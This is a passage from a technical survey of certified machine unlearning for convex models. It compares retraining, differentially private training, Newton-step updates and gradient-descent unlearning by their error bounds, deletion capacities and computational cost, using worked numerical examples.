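The path from w* to ŵ′ passes through ŵ, the minimiser on the full data. Since the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares,

‖ŵ′ − w*‖² ≤ 2‖ŵ − w*‖² + 2‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖².

The distance from w* to ŵ is ordinary sampling error, which would exist even if nobody asked for deletion. Allouah and colleagues bound it using the gradient of the empirical risk at w*. This gradient is an average of n independent vectors, each with mean zero and length at most L, so its expected squared length is at most L²/n. By strong convexity, the distance is at most the gradient's length divided by μ, so the expected squared distance is at most L²/(μ²n).

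The stability bound covers the rest of the path, from ŵ to ŵ′. Putting the pieces together, with κ = β/μ, gives

expected excess risk ≤ κ · (L²/μ) · [1/n + 4(m/(n − m))²].

This is of order 1/n + (m/n)², the retraining rate, as long as m stays below a fixed fraction of n. The second term is the unlearning penalty, which comes entirely from the missing data because retraining adds no noise.

Sekhari and colleagues' original bound for their method had a term of order m/n where this one has (m/n)². They had multiplied the distance the parameters move by L, the steepest slope the loss can have anywhere. Near w* the slope is close to zero, so a small movement raises the loss by much less than that. When 1% of the data is deleted, the term is 0.01 in their bound and 0.0001 in this one, before constants.

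Solving (m/n)² = α for m gives m = n√α, so retraining can handle a number of deletions of the same order as the limit from robust statistics. Regehr and colleagues also proved that no approximate method can improve on the order of the retraining rate, apart from the factor κ, unless ε is large compared with the number of parameters.

### A worked example

The example used here to compare retraining with other methods has n = 100,000 training points, m = 1,000 deletions, d = 100 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The loss constants L, μ, β and M are all 1, and the formulas drop numerical factors such as the 4 above. Retraining then has a sampling error of 1/n = 0.00001 and an unlearning penalty of (m/n)² = 0.0001, for a total of 0.00011. Keeping the factor of 4 and the exact n − m would give about 0.00042, so these figures are useful for comparing methods but are not forecasts for a real model.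 The values of d, ε and δ do not affect retraining.

| Deletions m | Sampling error 1/n | Penalty (m/n)², worst-case deletions | Total, worst-case deletions | Total, random deletions, 1/(n − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 0.00001001 |
| 316 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001003 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.0000101 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01001 | 0.0000111 |

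The sampling error and the penalty are equal when m = √n, or about 316. In the coin example, chance typically makes the number of heads in n fair flips differ from n/2 by about √n/2. Deleting √n heads shifts the estimate by about as much as this chance variation does. An adversary who can delete fewer than √n points adds less error than chance does, while one who can delete many more causes most of the error.

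This threshold grows more slowly than the dataset. With 100,000 points, √n is about 0.3% of the data, but with 100 million it is 0.01%. If the percentage of people who request deletion stays fixed as the dataset grows, the sampling error shrinks but the worst-case penalty does not. At a deletion rate of 1%, collecting more data cannot bring the worst-case bound for retraining below 0.0001.

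## Unlearning by training with differential privacy

Retraining loses accuracy only because there is less data, but the operator has to keep the training set and retrain for every request. Training with differential privacy avoids both burdens. If the training algorithm is differentially private for groups of m people, removing any m people's data beforehand would have changed the probabilities of the models it could produce only slightly. When those people ask for deletion, the operator erases their records and leaves the model unchanged.

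In the notation of Sekhari and colleagues, the unlearning algorithm Ā returns whatever model it receives, and the side information T(S) is empty. Unlearning then releases A(S), the reference run releases A(S∖U), and the two inequalities become

Pr[A(S) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S∖U) ∈ W] + δ

and the same with A(S) and A(S∖U) exchanged. This is differential privacy for datasets that differ by up to m records. An operator who changes nothing normally fails the unlearning definition, but here the randomness in training already hides the deletion set. Because the reference run is simply the learner on the retained data, the method also meets the stricter definition of Ginart and colleagues.

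### From one person to m people

Differential privacy usually protects one person at a time. Suppose training is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private in this sense. To extend the guarantee to a group, remove the deletion set one record at a time, which gives a chain of datasets from S₀ = S to S_m = S∖U. Let p_i be the probability that training on S_i produces a model in W. The first removal gives

p₀ ≤ e^ε₀ · p₁ + δ₀.

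The same bound holds for p₁ in terms of p₂, and substituting it gives

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε₀) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε₀) · δ₀.

After m removals, the result is

p₀ ≤ e^(mε₀) · p_m + δ₀ · (e^(mε₀) − 1)/(e^ε₀ − 1).

So ε grows in proportion to m, while δ grows faster, because each step multiplies the slack from the later ones. Sekhari and colleagues use a slightly looser version from Vadhan's tutorial *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017), with m·e^(mε₀)·δ₀ as the slack. The tutorial's *Errata* (Vadhan, 2017) note that several applications of the rule had omitted the factor m.

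The table shows what a model with ε₀ = 0.1 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁹ guarantees for larger groups.

| Group size m | ε for the group | δ for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.000000016 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0000014 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00021 |

At m = 50, the bound already allows an observer with even prior odds to be right 99.3% of the time. A guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for 1,000 people, as in the worked example, requires training with ε₀ = 0.001 and δ₀ of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per person.

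For Gaussian noise, the chain adds more noise than necessary. If one record can change the noiseless answer by at most Δ, then m records can change it by at most mΔ, so multiplying σ by m gives the whole group the original ε and δ. For 1,000 people, this means σ = 4,840Δ. The chain, with its much smaller δ₀, gives about 6,190Δ, or 28% more noise. Huang and Canonne get the same saving for training algorithms with many noisy steps by using zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which requires the Rényi divergence of every order q to be at most ρq. For Gaussian noise, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), and a group of m multiplies ρ by m².

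Both calculations cover the worst-case group of m people, though some groups influence a model far less than others. For noisy training, *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that an existing group bound did not distinguish between deletion sets that took different numbers of steps to unlearn in practice. A tight analysis for groups is still an open problem.

### The price of not knowing who will leave

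Regehr and colleagues argue that differentially private training loses accuracy because the algorithm "must hide all possible changes in advance". With 100,000 training points and 1,000 deletions, there are more than 10^2,400 possible deletion sets, and the same noise has to cover all of them.

In the ten-person mean example, if all answers lie between 0 and 1, the departure of two people can move the mean by up to 0.2. Hiding any such shift at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 × 0.2, or 0.97, which is nearly as large as the whole range of answers. An operator who knows which two people left can instead subtract their answers and compute the new mean exactly, without noise.

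For strongly convex losses, the stability bound gives the size of the shift to hide, which is of order m/n when L = μ = 1. Gaussian noise on that scale has σ of order (m/n)·√(log(1/δ))/ε in each of the d coordinates. Its expected squared length, and so the unlearning penalty, is of order

d · log(1/δ) · (m/(εn))².

In the worked example this penalty is about 0.115, compared with 0.0001 for retraining. For a single deletion it is only about 0.0000001, far below the sampling error of 0.00001, but it exceeds the sampling error at about nine deletions, compared with 316 for retraining. The model also incurs the full penalty before the first deletion request arrives.

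Huang and Canonne describe the unlearning guarantee as a bonus for operators who already need differential privacy for other reasons. They do not recommend differential privacy for unlearning alone. A model trained with ε₀ = 0.1, for example, meets an unlearning guarantee of ε = 1 for the removal of any ten people, with no further loss of accuracy.

### How many deletions the method allows

Huang and Canonne worked out the deletion capacity of this approach for a tolerated excess risk α. The table uses natural logarithms and sets all constants to 1 and α to 0.01.

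| Loss and guarantee | Order of the deletion capacity | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, δ > 0 | nεα/√(d log(1/δ)) | About 30 |
| Strongly convex, δ > 0 | nε√α/√(d log(1/δ)) | About 295 |
| Convex, δ = 0 | Between nεα²/d and nεα/d | Between 0.1 and 10 |

By the same rough count, retraining with a strongly convex loss allows n√α deletions, or 10,000. The figure of 30 for convex losses is slightly too high because it ignores sampling error of order 1/√n, or 0.003. Subtracting that error from the tolerance lowers the figure to about 20.

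The capacity for convex losses comes from an existing training algorithm, a noisy form of stochastic gradient descent. If it satisfies zCDP with parameter ρ, its excess risk is of order

1/√n + √d/(n√ρ).

The privacy parameter for a group of size m is m²ρ, so an (ε, δ) guarantee for the group requires √ρ to be about ε/(m√(log(1/δ))). With this value, the second term becomes m√(d log(1/δ))/(εn), and setting it equal to α and solving for m gives the capacity.

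To prove that no such method can do better, Huang and Canonne use the loss −⟨w, z⟩, which is hard to learn privately. Here w lies in the unit ball and each of the d coordinates of z is either 1/√d or −1/√d. The best w points in the direction of the data's average, so an accurate model reveals that direction. Steinke and Ullman had already proved that a differentially private algorithm estimating such an average from N people's data must have error at least of order √(d log(1/δ))/(εN). Huang and Canonne derive a lower bound of the same order for the excess loss.

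The factor m comes from copying records. Suppose an algorithm protects groups of m in a dataset of n points. We can run it on a dataset of N = n/m people, each entered m times. Replacing one person changes m records, which the algorithm can hide, so this procedure is differentially private in the ordinary sense for the N people. Copying doesn't change the average, so the limit for N people applies. With N = n/m, that limit becomes m√(d log(1/δ))/(εn), which matches the noisy training algorithm.

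For this loss, protecting any 1,000 of 100,000 records is thus as hard as ordinary differential privacy with 100 records. With 100 coordinates and ε = 1, the lower bound on the error is about 0.34, for an average whose length is at most 1. This argument requires the loss to be linear in the data, because a lower bound for single records does not in general imply one for groups.

Sekhari and colleagues' earlier bounds on deletion capacity left a wide gap. Because they used the chain for group privacy, their capacity for convex losses had log(m·e^ε/δ) in place of log(1/δ), which lowers the figure in the worked example from about 30 to 25. For the upper limit, they showed only that a method that ignores the deletion set may be unable to unlearn even one point when n is below about √d/ε. With d = 100 and ε = 1, this applies only to datasets of fewer than about ten points, so it places no limit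 on deletions from a dataset of 100,000.

The case δ = 0 is still unsettled for convex losses. Gaussian noise cannot give a guarantee with δ = 0, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves has no upper limit. Noise that can give one reduces accuracy more in high dimensions, which is why d appears in place of √d. Huang and Canonne's two bounds differ by a factor of α, and the lower one does not guarantee even one deletion in the worked example. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Regehr and colleagues combine group privacy with a 2021 result by Asi, Levy and Duchi to get a better rate, with a penalty of order (dm/(εn))². At that rate, the worked example allows about 100 deletions.

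The same method serves as a baseline when many users train a model together without a central server. In *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025), the method's guaranteed deletion capacity rises with the number of users and falls with the number of parameters.

### What "no side information" rules out

A method without side information uses only the released model and the deletion set, not the training data, saved copies of earlier models, stored gradients or a matrix of second derivatives. Huang and Canonne state their upper limit for all such methods, but the copying argument covers only algorithms that are differentially private for m changes. A method that uses the deletion set need not satisfy that condition.

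The mean is a counterexample to the broader claim. Updating it exactly requires only the released model, the deleted points and n, but allows on the order of n√α deletions, which is 10,000 in the worked example rather than 295. The capacities are therefore tight for methods that use neither side information nor the deletion set, as Regehr and colleagues describe them. In the abstract of their 2025 journal version, Huang and Canonne likewise refer to "DP-based" algorithms.

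### The case for storing nothing

Huang and Canonne's main argument for these methods is security. An operator who will never need the training data again can erase all of it once training ends, and a thief who breaks in later finds only a model that is already safe to publish. Sekhari and colleagues add that regulations may restrict how long an operator can keep raw user data. The drawback is that the operator must choose m before training. If more than m people eventually ask to leave, the guarantee weakens, and without the data the operator cannot retrain. (Huang and Canonne's chaining theorem covers requests that arrive in several batches, but only up to a total of m.)

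Leaving the model unchanged after a deletion also prevents attacks that compare the versions before and after. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that these attacks can expose people who never asked to be deleted. Suppose an operator publishes the median of the values 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, which is 5. If the person with 9 leaves and the operator then publishes the lower of the two middle values as the new median, this reveals the 4, which belongs to someone who stayed.

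Cohen and colleagues also attack a task that an operator can perform once with differential privacy, because one could object that an exact median was never private. Each record is a whole number from 1 to n. The operator counts how many times each number appears and reports roughly how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the answer by at most 1, so a little noise hides that record.

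1. The attacker contributes many copies of every number, always a multiple of three. The other records form a secret set in which each number appears at most once.
2. The attacker picks some numbers and deletes two copies of each. Among these, only the numbers in the secret set now have a remainder of 2, so the operator's next answer is roughly how many of them the secret set contains.
3. The attacker deletes a third copy of each, which restores the multiples of three, and repeats the process with other numbers.

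After about n such answers, the attacker can reconstruct the secret set unless the errors are at least of order √n. The sequence of answers is not differentially private, even though each answer may be. In a refined version of the attack, the number of records the attacker must control can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. Releasing one private answer and ignoring all later requests stops the attack. But Cohen and colleagues point out that definitions this strict also rule out simple services such as publishing an exact sum or running a public bulletin board.

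### The case for storing something

Storing side information can greatly increase the number of deletions an unlearning method can handle, and this information need not include raw records. The Newton method in Sekhari and colleagues' *Remember What You Want to Forget* stores one d × d matrix, where d is the number of parameters, and can handle more deletions than methods based on differential privacy. With 100 parameters, the matrix has 10,000 entries, regardless of the size of the dataset.

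Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* that a small summary of the data is not always enough. Their task is to report, after some deletions, whether any rule of a given type still fits all the remaining labelled data. For rules that label a number positive when it exceeds a cut-off, only two points, the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, determine which cut-offs are possible. But if people can delete any number of points, any other point may later become decisive, so the operator has to store information proportional to n. A single record can flip the answer in this task, so the result does not carry over directly to smooth losses, where one record has limited influence.

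Limiting the number of deletions can reduce storage, but for linear classifiers the storage required to handle k deletions still grows at least as fast as d^(k−1). Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also analyse a scheme in which each person holds a small file, called a ticket, and submits it with their deletion request. For the cut-off rules, the central store and each ticket need to hold only about log n times as much data as the two decisive points. Tickets reduce what a thief could steal from the operator, but people must keep them safe for as long as they might want to request deletion.

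## One Newton step followed by noise

For the mean, an operator can subtract the deleted answers and get the retrained model exactly. Most losses have no such formula, but the operator can use calculus to get a good estimate of where retraining would put the parameters and move the model there. The operator then adds only enough noise to hide the estimate's error, which is often much smaller than the shift the deletion causes.

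The estimate comes from Newton's method, a standard way to find a function's lowest point. Each step replaces the function with a bowl of constant curvature that matches its slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the bottom of the bowl. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), the statistician Pregibon noticed in 1981 that one such step predicts very well how a logistic regression changes when one data point is removed.

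### Hiding the leftover gradient

Guo and colleagues use the step for linear models such as logistic regression. They add a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² to each example's loss, which makes it μ-strongly convex. To delete one example, they compute

w⁻ = ŵ + H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the deleted example's loss at ŵ and H is the Hessian of the total loss on the retained data. At ŵ the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing one example upsets this balance, and the step goes to the point where the balance would return if the curvature stayed constant.

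The curvature usually changes a little over the Newton step, so a small gradient remains on the retained data. Its length is at most 4ML²/(μ²(n − 1)) if no input vector is longer than 1. Retraining would leave no gradient, so anyone who has the retained data could tell the updated model from a retrained one. The direction of the remaining gradient may also reveal something about the deleted example.

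Guo and colleagues mask this leftover by adding a linear term bᵀw to the training loss, where b is a random vector whose coordinates have standard deviation σ. The gradient of the ordinary loss at the trained parameters is then −b instead of zero. After a removal, it is −b plus the leftover. If the leftover is short enough, an observer can hardly distinguish this sum from another random draw. The (ε, δ) guarantee holds while the leftover's length is at most σε/c, with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

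At each removal, the operator adds a bound on the new leftover to a running total, and retrains once the total exceeds this limit. With σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 0.23. For logistic regression on 100,000 examples, the worst-case bound is 0.1 per removal if μ = 0.01, which allows two removals, but 10 if μ = 0.001, which allows none. Guo and colleagues therefore derived a second bound that the operator computes from the actual data. In their tests on handwritten digits, it was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, though still far above the true leftover. Removing oddly shaped digits added more to the total than removing typical ones.

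| Task | Model | One removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 3s from 8s (MNIST) | Logistic regression | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Scene photographs (LSUN) | Linear model on features from a public network | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Film reviews (SST) | Linear model on features from a public network | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Linear model on features from a differentially private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

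The method's speed comes with lower accuracy. On the scene photographs, a model that could handle over 10,000 removals at ε = 1 classified 83.3% of test images correctly, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. For the house numbers, Guo and colleagues compared their method with a network trained entirely with differential privacy, both set up for ten removals. At ε of about 0.1, their method's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 22.7% for the private network.

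### Storing a matrix instead of the data

Guo and colleagues' method needs the training data at deletion time. Sekhari and colleagues avoid this by storing one matrix, the average Hessian ∇²F̂(ŵ) over all n training points. When a deletion set U arrives, their algorithm does the following.

1. It computes a bound on the error of the Newton step, γ = 2ML²m²/(μ³n²), and the noise level σ = γ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.
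2. It removes the deleted points' share of the curvature: Ĥ = [n·∇²F̂(ŵ) − sum of ∇²f(ŵ, z) over U] / (n − m).
3. It takes the step: w̄ = ŵ + Ĥ⁻¹ · [sum of ∇f(ŵ, z) over U] / (n − m).
4. It draws Gaussian noise ν with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.
5. It releases w̄ + ν.

The algorithm does not need the retained data, because at ŵ the sum of the retained points' gradients is the negative of the sum of the deleted points' gradients. In the ten-person example, the deleted answers 0.9 and 0.7 have gradients of −0.4 and −0.2 at the old mean of 0.5. The Hessian is 1, so the step gives 0.5 − 0.6/8 = 0.425, which is exactly the new mean. The curvature is constant (M = 0), so γ is zero and the algorithm adds no noise.

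If the request is empty, step 3 does not change the parameters, so the reference run releases ŵ′ + ν, where ŵ′ is the minimiser on the retained data. The two outputs are Gaussians with the same σ and centres at most γ apart, so the (ε, δ) guarantee follows from the Gaussian mechanism.

### Why the error is of order (m/n)²

A Newton step is exact when the curvature is constant. If the Hessian is M-Lipschitz, the curvature between ŵ and ŵ′ changes by at most M times the distance between them. The step therefore mispredicts the gradient by at most (M/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖². Dividing by the smallest possible curvature, μ, turns this into an error in the parameters:

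‖ŵ′ − w̄‖ ≤ (M/(2μ)) · ‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖².

By the stability bound, the deletion moves the minimiser by at most 2Lm/(μn), which is of order m/n. Squaring this bound gives the γ in step 1, so the Newton step's error is only of order (m/n)².

Suppose, for example, that 80,000 of 100,000 coin flips are heads, and a model estimates the log-odds of heads, ln(p/(1 − p)), by minimising the logistic loss. The minimiser is ln 4, about 1.386. The table compares how far the minimiser moves when heads are deleted with the error left after one Newton step.

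| Heads deleted | Movement of the minimiser | Error after one Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0126 | 0.00005 |
| 2,000 | 0.0253 | 0.00019 |
| 4,000 | 0.0513 | 0.00079 |

Each doubling of the deletions roughly doubles the movement and quadruples the error.

When deletions are random, the error grows more slowly with their number. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the error is of order md/n², apart from logarithmic factors. With m = 1,000 deletions and d = 100 parameters, this is a tenth of m²/n². An operator still cannot add less noise, because the unlearning definition covers every deletion set. When the number of parameters is large relative to the data, one Newton step may not be accurate enough, and *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies adding a second step.

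### How much noise the step saves

In the worked example (100,000 points, 1,000 deletions, 100 parameters), the stability bound implies that the minimiser moves by at most about 0.0202. If an operator leaves the parameters at ŵ, the noise must hide this whole displacement. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that requires a standard deviation of 0.098 in each coordinate, which gives the noise vector a typical length of 0.98. After a Newton step, the noise only has to hide an error of 0.0002, so its typical length falls to 0.0097. It then adds at most about 0.00005 to the expected population risk, compared with 0.48 without the step.

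This hundredfold saving depends heavily on setting the constants to 1. The error bound has μ³ in the denominator, while the displacement bound has only μ. If μ is 0.1 instead of 1, both bounds are about 0.2, and the Newton step does not reduce the noise required. In general, the step helps only if m/n is below about μ²/(ML). Weakly penalised models often have a small μ, so the worst-case formula can give far more noise than the step's actual error requires.

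### The 2021 risk bound and the 2026 revision

Sekhari and colleagues proved that the excess population risk of their method is at most of order

mL²/(μn) + ML³m²·√(d log(1/δ))/(μ³n²ε).

The first term comes from the movement of the parameters and the second from the noise. From this they derived a deletion capacity of at least

c · n√ε / (d log(1/δ))^(1/4),

where c depends on the loss constants. The corresponding capacity for differentially private training has √d in the denominator. For a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000 but d^(1/4) is only about 32. The capacity also holds for convex losses that are not strongly convex, if the operator adds a penalty.

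Regehr and colleagues kept the algorithm but, as in their analysis of retraining, used smoothness to bound the risk by a squared distance instead of L times the distance. Squaring affects both terms, and the new bound is of order

κ(L²/μ) · [1/n + (m/(n − m))²] + β(ML²/μ³)² · d·m⁴·log(1/δ)/(ε²n⁴).

In the worked example, with numerical factors dropped, the 2021 bound is about 0.013 and the 2026 bound is about 0.00012. If the tolerated excess risk is 0.01, the 2021 bound allows about 790 deletions and the 2026 bound allows about 5,000. Retraining allows 10,000 by the same rough estimate.

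| Deletions m | Missing data, (m/n)² | Noise | Total, including 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.000011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000115 | 0.00012 |
| 3,000 | 0.0009 | 0.00093 | 0.0018 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.115 | 0.125 |

The penalty for noise is smaller than the penalty for missing data until about 2,900 deletions, then quickly becomes the larger of the two. The method saves time and storage, but its bound contains the whole retraining rate plus a noise term, so there is no reason from the bound to expect better accuracy than retraining. A version with δ = 0 uses Laplace noise and has d² in place of d·log(1/δ), which raises the noise term for 1,000 deletions to 0.0001, the same as the penalty for missing data.

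### What the step costs to compute

The stored Hessian has d² entries, which is a trillion for a model with a million parameters. Forming it takes on the order of nd² operations, once, after training. Sekhari and colleagues say a deletion takes as long as inverting a d × d matrix, which is about d³ operations with ordinary methods. The algorithm must also compute the deleted points' Hessians, which adds about md² operations. In the worked example, computing these Hessians takes 10 million operations, compared with one million for the inversion.

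If deletion requests arrive one at a time, the operator has to invert a new matrix for each. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) avoids this with the infinitesimal jackknife, an older statistical approximation that uses the Hessian of the full dataset for every deletion. The operator inverts it once, and each deletion then takes about d² operations instead of d³. The combined effect of several deletions is also the sum of their individual effects.

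The approximation is slightly less accurate. For the ten-person mean, it divides by 10 instead of 8 and gives 0.44 instead of 0.425, so the noise has to hide an error even when the curvature is constant. Suriyakumar and Wilson show that the total error is still of order (m/n)² if the curvature is bounded, and they obtain the same order of deletion capacity as Sekhari and colleagues. But their algorithm evaluates every gradient at the original ŵ, so the system has to keep information that depends on deleted data.

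They also handle penalties that have no second derivative. One is the ℓ₁ penalty, the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which sets many parameters to exactly zero. Their algorithm takes the step using the smooth part of the loss alone, which gives a point v. It then looks for the parameters θ that minimise

½(v − θ)ᵀH(v − θ) + λπ(θ),

where π is the penalty and λ its strength. This restores the zeros, although the Gaussian noise that follows makes every parameter non-zero again.

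In a test that deleted 5,000 of the handwritten 3s and 8s, about 40% of the data, the jackknife was on average 2,611 times as fast as retraining and 2,045 times as fast as the Newton step. For a model with an ℓ₁ penalty that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it was 30 times as fast as retraining. Accuracy fell only slightly in both tests. Suriyakumar and Wilson fixed the noise parameter at 0.01 in these tests, so the accuracy figures apply to that noise level, whatever ε it corresponds to.

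### Storing one vector per training point

For large models even one Hessian is too big to store. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, instead prepare a separate correction for each training point by following the training run. Suppose a second run starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches but skips the point u. Let D be the difference between the two runs' parameters. At each training step with step size η, D changes to approximately

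(I − ηH)D,

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the current batch. If the batch contains u, the gradient of u, times η and divided by the batch size, is added to this. Software can compute the product HD directly, at about the cost of a gradient, without forming H. The final D is the correction for u. To delete several points, the operator adds their corrections to the model, followed by noise.

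| Method | Preparation | Storage | Deleting m points together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step | nd² (10⁹) | d² (10⁴) | d³ + md² (about 10⁷) |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | nd² + d³ (10⁹) | d² (10⁴) | d² + md (about 10⁵) |
| One vector per point | n²d (10¹²) | nd (10⁷) | md (10⁵) |

The figures in brackets are for the worked example, where the dataset is much larger than the model and the vectors take a thousand times more storage than the Hessian. The vectors take less storage than the Hessian only when d exceeds n, as in many neural networks. They also depend on individual records, so Qiao and colleagues suggest that users could store their own vectors, as with tickets.

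One experiment deleted 20% of the data, one point at a time. For a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters, the method took 0.0073 seconds to process the deletions, compared with 23 seconds for the jackknife, 509 for the Newton step and about 680 for retraining. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, its accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 86.25% for both the jackknife and the Newton step, and 87.75% for retraining. For a small neural network, its accuracy was 91.5%, about two percentage points below retraining, but with ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, which give practically no formal protection.

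The theoretical claims are harder to accept. Qiao and colleagues bound the error by a term of order mρⁿ, with ρ < 1, so it should shrink exponentially as the dataset grows. Yet with 30% of the data deleted, their method's measured distance from the retrained logistic regression was 0.21, only slightly less than the Newton step's 0.25. Their deletion capacity, of order (1/ρ)ⁿ/√d, eventually exceeds the number of points in the dataset as n grows. They derive this capacity from a risk bound that assumes the n − m retained points are independent draws, which is reasonable when deletions are random but not when they are chosen. The error bound does not require convexity, but they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all its conditions.

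### When the deleted data helped choose the settings

All these methods assume that the training settings would have been the same without the deleted data. Suriyakumar and Wilson show how this assumption can fail when the operator chooses the penalty strength by cross-validation, which leaves out each point in turn and picks the strength whose models best predict the left-out points.

Their example estimates a mean from n − 1 points at −1/n and one outlier at n. The operator can choose either no penalty or an infinite one, which forces the estimate to 0. With the outlier in the data, cross-validation picks the infinite penalty, so the estimate is 0. If the outlier is then deleted on request, a Newton step under the same penalty leaves the estimate at 0. Repeating the whole procedure without the outlier would select no penalty and give −1/n. The squared loss has constant curvature, so the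 Newton method adds no noise, and an observer who knows the retained data can tell the two results apart every time.

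## Further gradient descent followed by noise

A single Newton step leaves an error that the operator can mask with noise but cannot reduce. Gradient descent can make the error as small as the operator likes by taking many small steps, each in the direction in which the average loss falls fastest. On a smooth, strongly convex loss, every step shrinks the distance to the minimiser by at least a constant factor. The method does not require a d × d matrix or a limit on how quickly the curvature changes. Allouah and colleagues use it for unlearning as follows.

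1. Train on all n points until the parameters are within a small distance r of the empirical minimiser ŵ.
2. When a deletion request arrives, continue from those parameters on the retained data alone, until they are within r of the new minimiser ŵ′.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate and release the result.

In the ten-person example, the average loss on the eight retained answers has slope w − 0.425 at w. With a step size of ½, each step halves the distance to 0.425. From the old mean of 0.5, the model moves to 0.4625, then to about 0.444, and after five steps it is within 0.0024 of 0.425. Retraining from 0 takes eight steps to get that close.

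Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi had already combined gradient descent with noise in *Descent-to-Delete* (2021), which covers long streams of deletion requests. Allouah and colleagues generalise the analysis to any optimiser with a known convergence rate and add bounds on population risk.

### Why both runs end in the same place

The reference run trains on the retained data from an ordinary starting point, stops within r of ŵ′ and adds the same noise. Unlearning starts from a model that depends on the deleted records, but it also stops within r of ŵ′. The two results are therefore at most 2r apart before the noise is added, whatever the deleted records contained. The Gaussian mechanism with Δ = 2r then gives the guarantee.

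This argument depends on ŵ′ being the only minimiser. If the loss had two global minima, further descent from the old model could converge to one and the reference run to the other, and extra steps would not bring the two models together. The loss need not be convex. Allouah and colleagues mention principal component analysis and matrix completion as non-convex problems with a unique global minimum, although the optimiser must still be able to find it.

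To choose r and σ, the operator sets a target a for the excess empirical risk on the retained data. The guarantee is in Rényi form, with the divergence of every order q at most qρ, as in zCDP. The settings are

σ² = a/(2βd) and r² = aρ/(4βd).

The target a limits the total noise, so each coordinate gets less noise when there are more parameters. Less noise can hide only a smaller gap, and a stricter guarantee (a smaller ρ) also requires a smaller gap. The optimiser must therefore get closer to the minimiser when d is large or ρ is small. Substituting the settings gives (2r)²/(2σ²) = ρ, which confirms the guarantee.

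Extra precision is cheap because the distance shrinks geometrically. Each pass over the data takes about nd operations, and with κ treated as a constant the whole update takes on the order of

nd · log(1 + (d/(aρ)) · (Lm/n)²).

Increasing the number of parameters from 100 to a million makes r a hundred times smaller. If each pass halves the distance, that adds about seven passes, though each pass also takes longer. For the Newton method, the same increase multiplies the noise term in the risk bound by 10,000.

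### How many deletions, and how quickly

Allouah and colleagues bound the excess population risk by

3κa + (6βL²/μ²) · [1/n + (m/n)²].

The operator can reduce *a* by running more passes, so the limit comes from the missing data. For a tolerated risk α, and n at least of order 1/α, the deletion capacity is of order n√α. This does not depend on the number of parameters. Sekhari and colleagues had left open whether such a capacity was possible.

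The table gives rough capacities for the worked example with α = 0.01, and for the same example with a million parameters.

| Method | 100 parameters | 1,000,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | 295 | 3 |
| Newton step and noise | 5,000 | 540 |
| Gradient descent and noise | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Retraining from scratch | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Retraining has the same capacity, so these figures alone are no reason to prefer gradient descent followed by noise. Allouah and colleagues therefore also compare methods by computational deletion capacity, the number of deletions possible within a time budget T. The budget covers training as well as unlearning, because otherwise an operator could compute the minimiser for every possible subset of the data in advance and count each deletion as instant.

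For gradient descent that starts training at w₀, this capacity is at least of order

n · αρ · exp(T/(2nd)) / (L · d · ‖w₀ − ŵ‖).

One pass takes about nd operations, so every two extra passes multiply the capacity by about 2.7, ignoring constants. The Newton method cannot process any deletions until T reaches about nd², which is 100 passes in the worked example. After that, it can process any number. For differentially private training, Allouah and colleagues use the n²d running time of a 2014 algorithm, which is 100,000 passes.

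They tested the accuracy gap between their method and differential privacy on least-squares regression with artificial data. The model had 100 parameters and 10,000 training points, of which they deleted 20 at random. They set ρ to 1, which converts to an ε of about 7.8 at δ = 0.00001. The baseline was differentially private stochastic gradient descent with a guarantee for groups of 20 points, and it usually ran for ten times as many passes as their method. They report that the results confirmed the gap.

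The test is fairly easy because randomly deleting 0.2% of the data barely affects accuracy, and the baseline used the chain rule for group privacy, which adds more noise than Gaussian mechanisms need. The comparison also omits retraining, which is harder to beat on accuracy.

### The error in the original proof

The risk bound above comes from a corrected version. The paper that Allouah and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 contained a mistake in the step from empirical to population risk. Regehr and colleagues explain that the proof expanded the population risk F around an empirical minimiser. Smoothness gives

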